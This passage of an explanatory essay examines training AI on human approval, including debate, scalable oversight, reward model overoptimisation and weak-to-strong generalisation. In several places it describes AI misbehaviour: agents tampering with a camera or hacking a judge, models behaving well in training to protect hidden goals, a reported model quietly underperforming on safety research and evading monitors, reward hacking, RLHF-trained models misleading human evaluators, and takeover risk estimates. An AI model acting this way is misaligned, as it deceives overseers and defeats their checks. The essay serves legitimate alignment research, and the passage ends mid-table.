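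The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano concludes that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though he would accept a person taking a few days, with help from other AI systems, to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds.

Yudkowsky objected that the agent might conclude from its examples that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, but learn a measure that differs from theirs. It could then predict that they would approve of a drastic action that scores well on its measure, even one that kills the user. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously terrible prediction of what a person would approve of, so the question is how hard it is for a system to notice that.

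Ryan Carey, another researcher, thought Christiano's claim held for the kinds of action people ordinarily take. But an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval will also consider very unusual ones, where its model of the user is least reliable. Karpathy's imaginary Go program fails in the same way when it finds strange positions that the reward model overrates.

In Yudkowsky's example, the prediction is false, and the user would be horrified if the agent showed her the plan first. Having her review the plan before the agent acts could therefore prevent the disaster. The hacked camera is a harder case because the prediction is correct, and she would approve of the plan after watching the video.

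### The debate between Yudkowsky and Irving

Geoffrey Irving, who proposed training by debate with Christiano and Amodei, is much more hopeful. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute discussion between him and Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They started by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, holding a hand low or high to show how much they disagreed.

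Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of making AI that is far more capable than people do what they intend. He expects that neither current human institutions nor any that closely resemble them can solve it. Irving strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can do, so it could be true even if a technical solution exists. They then discussed how Irving's new organisation could make a difference, and scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

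Irving used to be chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and now has the same role at Resolution, an alignment research group. He describes the group's work as a portfolio of bets on the safety of superintelligence, so he isn't relying on debate alone.

Irving had helped set out a case for optimism a year earlier, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists four ingredients that would together solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour: debate itself, guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

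In the vault example, debate would give one AI system a reason to expose another's plan to fool the camera. Guarantees about exploration would ensure that training had tried enough strategies for the first system to find this objection. A solution to obfuscated arguments would stop the other system from hiding the tampering in an argument too long for anyone to search. Good human input would ensure that the judge was right about the small question left at the end, such as whether two frames of the video were identical.

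Yudkowsky's argument about learnable errors applies most directly to that last ingredient. If judges share misconceptions even about small questions, both debaters can learn to exploit them. But Irving's approach requires much less of a judge than ordinary approval does. Someone who could never follow the vault's whole plan might still notice that a clock on the wall had stopped.

The case also depends on the debaters sticking to argument. Steven Byrnes has worried, as he thinks Yudkowsky does, that a debater capable enough to make important discoveries might try to win by hacking the judge. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people are very capable without pursuing victory so ruthlessly, and that he saw no reason AI systems couldn't be the same. Byrnes put the chance that a simple version of debate would produce destructive motives above 50%, but he wasn't convinced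 that disaster was nearly certain. Shah said his own estimate of disaster in such a case was unstable, perhaps 30%, though 50% was also plausible.

### How close researchers think the problem is

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, did not think AI had reached this point in late 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considered most language models at the time "pretty well aligned" and wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading records of their actions. He said AI help was useful with some records because they were so long, not because people couldn't understand them.

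He expects oversight to become much harder once systems are smarter than their overseers. Today, when a reviewer finds a problem, developers can change the training and check whether the problem has gone. If the reviewer can't tell good behaviour from bad, nobody can run that check.

Hubinger worries most about a route to deception that does involve a motive. Developers have commercial reasons to train AI on long tasks such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps. Enough of this training could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. It would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers left those goals alone, and its good marks would then be weak evidence of what it would do later. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning possibility, though he thought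 developers had done too little such training to test it.

Hubinger sees more promise in examining a model's internal workings, which is also where ARC expects to find a solution to ELK. A more capable model may be better at acting well during a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at keeping the test out of its internal reasoning. He also wants researchers to deliberately build models with known faults, so they can check whether an oversight method detects them.

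In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Reviewers can overlook poor work that they would understand if they looked closely.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human ability is not a ceiling for AI and that superintelligent AI would very probably pursue the wrong goals. By contrast, the researcher Quintin Pope told the podcaster Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved".

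Christiano, whose proposals gave approval a central role, now thinks AI could soon be seriously dangerous. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers continued without costly precautions. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but gave these estimates as a private citizen.

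According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will work out a solution themselves as they improve. Hubinger also wants AI to do much of this research, but he thinks people must keep working on the hardest parts too, partly because otherwise they won't be able to tell the AI how well it is doing.

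## Is judging good work easier than producing it?

Many people who can't sing can hear when a singer is off key. If people can judge an AI's work in the same way, training on their approval can produce skill that they lack. In the earlier example, the approver recognised answer B as better than her own. If people can't judge work that is better than they could produce, the training will mostly teach the AI to do what they can already do, or to appear to do better.

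### Leike's case that judging is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If employers learned nothing from these evaluations, Leike argues, promotions would be essentially random, and companies that didn't evaluate employees would do better.

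His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 63% of them, because both would reject most papers. Committees can also agree because they share a bias, such as a liking for fashionable topics.

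Several of Leike's other examples depend on an external check. Football fans can read the scoreboard, and phone buyers can see how long the battery lasts. But buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the bottle, and Leike notes that poor products often flood such markets. He considers it an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. A reviewer who has to approve a program before anyone runs it may find it easier to rewrite the program than to find a flaw someone has hidden in it.

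Leike also names tasks that are harder to judge than to do. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He expects deliberate deception to make judging harder too. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss the weakness.

### What P versus NP does and does not show

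Leike's most formal evidence comes from complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A large sudoku may take a long time to solve, but checking a completed grid is quick. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

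The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that this supports Leike's general claim. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture can't show how many of the tasks people care about have easily checked solutions. His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts (eventually stops). Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

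One reply is that the person who asked for the program can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Similarly, someone who multiplies two large primes can hand over the primes, so the judge doesn't have to factor the product. A judge can often make her job easier by demanding evidence along with the work. This doesn't help when an expert can't explain her reasons, or when the producer benefits from hiding a flaw.

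How hard it is to judge work also depends on what the judge has to confirm. An engineer can usually confirm a security hole that someone else has pointed out, but confirming that a program has none is much harder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly check that it works. But a visitor who sees the photos load still can't tell whether a stranger could read her messages.

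Training on comparisons requires the approver to tell which of two answers is better, not to recognise the best possible one. For example, a delivery driver can add up the distances to tell which of two routes through 50 towns is shorter, although nobody knows a fast general way to check that a route is the shortest possible. If the driver keeps choosing the shorter route, a system can learn from his choices to produce better routes than he would have planned himself.

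In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth disagrees with what he takes to be Christiano's view, that verification is generally easy. He thinks people could safely delegate much more work if it were. He suspects that the ordinary goods in his own house have flaws their buyers never noticed.

But judging work can be hard and still be easier than producing it. A buyer who misses a flaw in her fridge would probably find it even harder to build a better one. This difference is enough for approval to teach a system skills the approver lacks, but it doesn't let the approver be sure that the system's work contains no hidden danger.

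### Learning from people who cannot do the task

The simulated backflip shows that judging can be much easier than doing. Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot to flip, land upright and flip again, and 800 to teach a different robot to move forward on one leg.

They also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked almost as well as training on the score itself. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less useful than error-free comparisons generated from the score.

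In the driving game Enduro, the same learning algorithm did better when trained on human feedback than when trained on the game's score. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an untrained player rarely does by chance. The contractors who gave the feedback also favoured clips in which the car was making progress towards passing, so the system had something to learn from before it scored any points. In Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The method depends on whether people can see progress in a second or two of video.

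*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a system could learn from poor performances and do better than the best of them. The method, T-REX, starts with recordings of gameplay ranked from worst to best. A network learns from short excerpts, using the Bradley–Terry formula, to give better play a higher total reward. A new agent then practises the game to maximise this learned reward.

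The researchers used 12 recordings of partly trained agents for each of eight Atari games. The table compares the best recording's score with the average scores of agents trained by T-REX and by imitation.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
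| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, while imitation did worse than the average recording in all eight. A ranking contains information that a single performance lacks, because it shows what changes as play improves. If the better players in a set of recordings drive further, the agent can learn to drive further than any of them.

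Training on a learned reward can also go wrong. In Pong, the network learned to favour long games over winning ones. In Hero, the agent scored nothing. In Qbert, the agent got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. The learned reward matched the real score poorly in that game, so the result was partly luck.

The rankings behind the table came from the real scores, not human judgement. In a further test, online workers watched pairs of recordings and chose the better player. Even after the researchers took the most common of six votes, the rankings were only 63% to 88% accurate. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. So rough human judgement can lead to better play than anything the judges saw. The result doesn't show that the agents played better than the workers could have, because the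 workers didn't play.

### Whether language models judge better than they write

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three abilities within the same language model:

- generation, which is writing an answer;
- discrimination, which is saying whether an answer has a flaw;
- critique, which is describing the flaw so that a person can see it.

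In one example, a summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom. A model can discriminate just by saying that the summary is flawed, but to critique the summary it has to point out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

If a model is better at judging answers than at writing them, it can improve its work by writing several and keeping the one it rates highest. If it is better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, a person who relies on its criticism will miss some of the flaws it detects.

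The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. Only large models could improve their summaries by revising them. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and describing them narrowed as models grew, which suggests that large models still had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. Leike, who worked on the study, later called the gap surprisingly small but worried that it didn't shrink.

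The study also shows that people can find even modest work hard to judge. Human labellers found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' answers and in less than 70% of the best models'. The better models probably made fewer mistakes, but some of their mistakes may also have been harder to see. When a writer hid a flaw in a summary, labellers working without AI help found it only 27% of the time, though they had no time limit. These labellers could write such summaries themselves, but finding a hidden flaw is a different task.

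### How hard a system can push a reward model

Overoptimisation can spoil the results even when the judge is perfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how it develops as a system is optimised more strongly to score well with a reward model.

Human ratings would have cost too much, so the experiment replaced the human approver with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined true quality as the score this model gave. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels.

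The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to produce answers that score higher. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

To compare results, they measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the language model's original behaviour, using a quantity called KL divergence. It is zero when nothing has changed. With d as its square root and R as the average gold score, these curves fitted the results:

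Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is 0 at the original model's average score, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's mistakes then reduce it. Both depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the curve calculated with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

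| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Average true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and a quality of α²/(4β) = 1.25. Choosing from ten answers achieves more than 70% of that gain. Beyond about 1,400 answers, choosing from more makes the result worse, and at about 200 billion the chosen answer would be no better on average than a random one.

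The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moves the language model much further from its original behaviour than best-of-n does for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

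One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so even the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge.

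### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. An answer with predicted score s then has an expected true quality of

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The reward model exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls as scores rise only if the errors behave differently among the highest-scoring answers. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when an answer is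 already much too long.

The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment leaves out every mistake a human approver would make. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the experiment's main limitation. Real people's mistakes would add to the problem.

Collecting new comparisons during training can help, because people can mark down bad behaviour when it appears. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model k times during training would add β × d × log k to the final quality, if each new model works as well as the last.

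The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality, and the reinforcement-learning curve fit those results well too. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

### How much more judgement helps

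Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

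Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Improvement slows as comparisons increase, for the same reason that the tallest person in a crowd of a million isn't much taller than the tallest in a crowd of a thousand. With σ = 1, p = 1 and no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.9 after a thousand comparisons and at most 5.4 after a million.

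The formula also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while with a higher K the system starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also held when they added random mistakes to the comparisons, as their theory predicts, but they did not add systematic mistakes. The study therefore supports the idea that many rough judgements can produce large gains, but only if the judges are right on average.

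### Whether RLHF makes people worse judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when human judges can be wrong. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

People then judged the work without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF. For the questions, 35 people hired online had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers were right and paid people more for judging correctly.

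| Task and reward model | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

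The answers were hardly any more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. In one case, people's judgments were wrong more often than coin tosses would have been. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made fewer contradictory arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

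*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the experiment. The code cut the texts so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the language model didn't have enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the text at all, so it couldn't determine which answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded good.

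Chandna and colleagues reran the second set-up in the table with the full text and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The same model learned little when they shortened the texts again. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the tests with people. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if similar problems explained most of the effect on programs.

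That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who point out that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they deliberately hid the text from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article.

This is a reasonable way to study hurried judges, but it makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The rerun suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what the judge can see. When a reward model could check an argument against the text, it rewarded correct answers, even though it was trained on people's general preferences and not on an answer key.

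### Rubrics and AI graders

Developers can try to make judging easier with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or an AI grader checks one by one. For advice about a medicine, the criteria might be that the answer gives the right dose and warns against alcohol. Each item is easier to judge than the advice as a whole, but an answer could satisfy every item and still recommend the wrong medicine. Training on the rubric does not penalize mistakes that the list leaves out.

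An AI grader can also read long texts that a person has no time for. But the studies by Gao and by Aouad treat an AI model's scores as the truth, so they can't show how often such a grader would agree with a careful person. The gold model favored the pothole answer, which suggests that AI graders need checking too.

Byrnes doubted that people could reliably judge research on AI alignment. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of this research are easier to evaluate than others. Leike argues that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers who found a solution couldn't convince the others either. This is a fair point about human research, but AI could make the problem worse by producing convincing mistakes much faster than people can check them.

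### What would settle the question

A good test would need human approvers, a frontier model of 2026 and a hidden record of the right answers, and none of these experiments combined all three. Researchers would first have each approver do some of the tasks herself, to measure her skill. They would then train the model only on her judgements, saving copies during training.

If later copies kept getting more accurate and passed the approver's level, it would support Leike's view. If her approval kept rising while accuracy peaked below her level and then fell, it would support Wentworth's view for that kind of task. The researchers would also need to ask her to rate a sample of the final answers directly. If she disliked them, the error would come from the reward model, and if she liked wrong answers, it would come from her judgement. Giving some approvers ten minutes and others several days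 would show whether more thought corrects their mistakes.

Tasks with known answers may be unusually easy to judge, which would favour Leike's view. Researchers could reduce this bias by using questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, approvers could rate proposed battery designs, and the model could learn from those ratings alone. Engineers would then build a random sample of the model's designs and some of the approvers' own, and measure how well each battery worked.

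## Do strong models copy the errors of weaker supervisors?

A model that perfectly predicts an approver's ratings also predicts her mistakes. But developers stop training long before prediction is perfect, and a large model starts with far more knowledge than the ratings contain. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether the supervisor's mistakes or the large model's existing knowledge has more influence, using a small language model in place of the human approver. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor.

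Burns and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, reasoned that the supervisor may not have to teach the task. A model that can write complicated code probably already has information about whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to show the model which question to answer.

### How the experiment works

1. Take a set of questions with known answers and split it in half. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on the true answers to one half.
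2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on true answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.
5. Test all three models on new questions.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

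A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

In one experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old classifier that labeled 56.6% of the test images correctly. A classifier built on a stronger vision model scored 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

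A small model makes the same mistake every time it is given the same question, so a student that outperforms it has done more than average out random error. In the language tasks, the supervisor labels each proposed answer right or wrong. A student that correctly accepts an answer its supervisor rejected has come close to exceeding the supervisor in sense 4, because the supervisor was shown the answer and still misjudged it. The ceiling argument rules this out only if the system learns from approval alone. Here the student has also had pre-training, the long initial training in which a language model learns to predict text.

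### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest.

| Task | What the models had to do | PGR with plain training | PGR with the best extra method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Judge whether an answer or statement is right | Above 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
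| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Predict which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40%, but only by using true labels to decide when to stop |

The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to training on human approval. People's preferences also served as the correct answers in that task, so even a PGR of 100% would only mean that the student predicted those preferences as well as it could.

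In chess, larger students trained by the same supervisor recovered less of the performance gap, and some did worse than they had without the extra training. Training in smaller steps helped. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on. Christiano hoped to raise an approver's competence in similar stages, though no person took part in this experiment. The same procedure helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

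### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement on language tasks came from rewarding the student for trusting its own opinion. The researchers changed the quantity that training minimises to

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student was trained at first to match the supervisor and then increasingly to match its own verdicts.

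Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, but the student judges it true. When α is 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards 82.5% instead of 30%.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. It also depended on knowing what share of answers should be yes, because the researchers set the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counted as yes. That works for a balanced set of true and false statements, but an approver rating essays or business plans has no known share to use.

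### Signs of copying

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions, the student has copied some mistakes. After plain training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

Longer training made the copying worse. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every label once. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels captured only about a third of the gain.

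Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. We would expect the opposite if more capable models simply got better at predicting their supervisor. The researchers suspected that large models have trouble learning the errors of small ones, at least from limited data. They tested this by creating labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes.

Students did far better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but they quickly learned to copy mistakes that fell on the longest questions, because that pattern is easy to learn. In the most extreme test, each question came with a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion, which the student could easily copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. Chatbots are often in a similar position, because users state their own opinion before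 asking for the chatbot's.

A student model can also learn more than its output shows. The researchers used true labels to train simple classifiers to read answers from a model's internal activity. These classifiers were right 72% of the time before the model had trained on the weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on true labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, which gives some support to ARC's hope of getting honest answers from a model's internal activity.

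### Why a student can correct its teacher

Lang and colleagues gave one explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets one sarcastic review wrong, but labels most similar reviews correctly. If the student represents these reviews similarly, it can't easily give one of them a different answer, so it corrects the mistake. If the supervisor gets every sarcastic review wrong, the labels on similar reviews are wrong too, and the student learns the mistake.

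A systematic error is therefore one that follows a pattern the student can represent, which the student can't correct by learning from the supervisor's judgments of similar reviews. Even if a supervisor repeated a mistake on the same review a hundred times, the student could still correct it this way if the supervisor was right about similar reviews.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), connected the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. When errors are squared differences, their result is

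student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions, after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the true answers, so this would be an easy way to estimate how much the student improves on the supervisor.

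The result requires that the student could represent the truth, and that a blend of any two models it could learn is also a model it could learn. The first condition matters because a student too simple to learn the task would also disagree with its supervisor a great deal, and would be wrong. Training all the parameters of a large neural network doesn't meet the second condition.

### Pre-training and the limit set by bias

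*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why the student has to start with some knowledge. In its mathematical model, learning a task means finding one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress, even with true labels, because noise overwhelms the signal. Pre-training can start the student close enough to the correct direction for the weak supervisor's labels to help.

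If d is the student's distance from the truth, then near the truth

pull towards the truth ≥ μ × d² − φ × d

Here μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student toward the truth, and φ is the most that the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The right side is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.01, for example, the formula guarantees progress only while the student is more than 0.02 from the truth. Halving φ halves that distance, but collecting more labels with the same bias doesn't change it.

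This fits the experiments, where students improved at first and then stopped improving or got worse. The proof covers only students that start very close to the right direction, within about 0.6 to 6 degrees for the examples the researchers calculated. In their simulations, students could start up to about 50 degrees away and still succeed.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of saved copies of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, from different stages of pre-training. Early copies failed to outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared later, in a fairly sharp transition, as the models' internal activity came to represent concepts more clearly. An approver's labels may therefore do little to help a model that hasn't already learned something about the subject.

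### Students no larger than their teachers

A student model can outperform its teacher without being larger. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for linear regression, the method Goldberg used to model his psychologists. The teacher fits its weights to noisy data. The student has the same number of weights and follows the same training rule, but is trained only on the teacher's predictions for new inputs.

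If the student is trained on at least as many independent examples as it has weights, it can recover all the teacher's weights and will copy all the teacher's errors. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the teacher's predictions perfectly, and the rule picks the set with the smallest weights, which leaves out part of what the teacher learned. The student does better than the teacher if the missing part is mostly noise, and worse if it is mostly signal. With too few examples, the student loses too much of the signal.

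The best number of labels depends on how noisy the teacher is and how unevenly the inputs vary. In some cases, the student outperforms the teacher in two separate ranges of label counts but does worse than the teacher between them. In some cases where the student has more features than the teacher, adding labels always helps if the student is large enough.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar effect. Beyond a certain number, more labels from the teacher reduced the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. So a developer can't assume that collecting more judgements from a biased approver will improve the system.

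### When the less accurate supervisor teaches better

A model that copies only some kinds of error may learn more from a supervisor who makes larger mistakes. Suppose one teacher overrates neat handwriting, which adds 4 to the squared error of her marks, and another overrates long essays, which adds only 1. If neatness is unrelated to anything in the text, a model that reads typed copies will learn the second teacher's error but not the first's, so the first teacher's marks will train a better model even though they are less accurate.

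Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out when students that learn linearly copy their supervisors' errors. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the supervisors' largest error and 6 when it can. These figures could arise, for instance, if the supervisors' error consists of two parts, 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. Its error is then 2 + 1 if it drops the larger part and 2 + 4 if it drops the smaller.

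Without true labels, developers can't always tell whether a student will do better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai describe two worlds that look identical in unlabelled data. In one, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels has an error 3 lower than the supervisor's, while in the other its error is 1 higher. Developers can distinguish the two cases with some true labels. The number they need depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

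### Learning when to trust a label

A developer could also throw away the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on questions with known answers to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its answer is right. They then used the network to choose which of the supervisor's labels to train a student on for other questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models they tested. In the last three columns, each student trained on the same number of examples.

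| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
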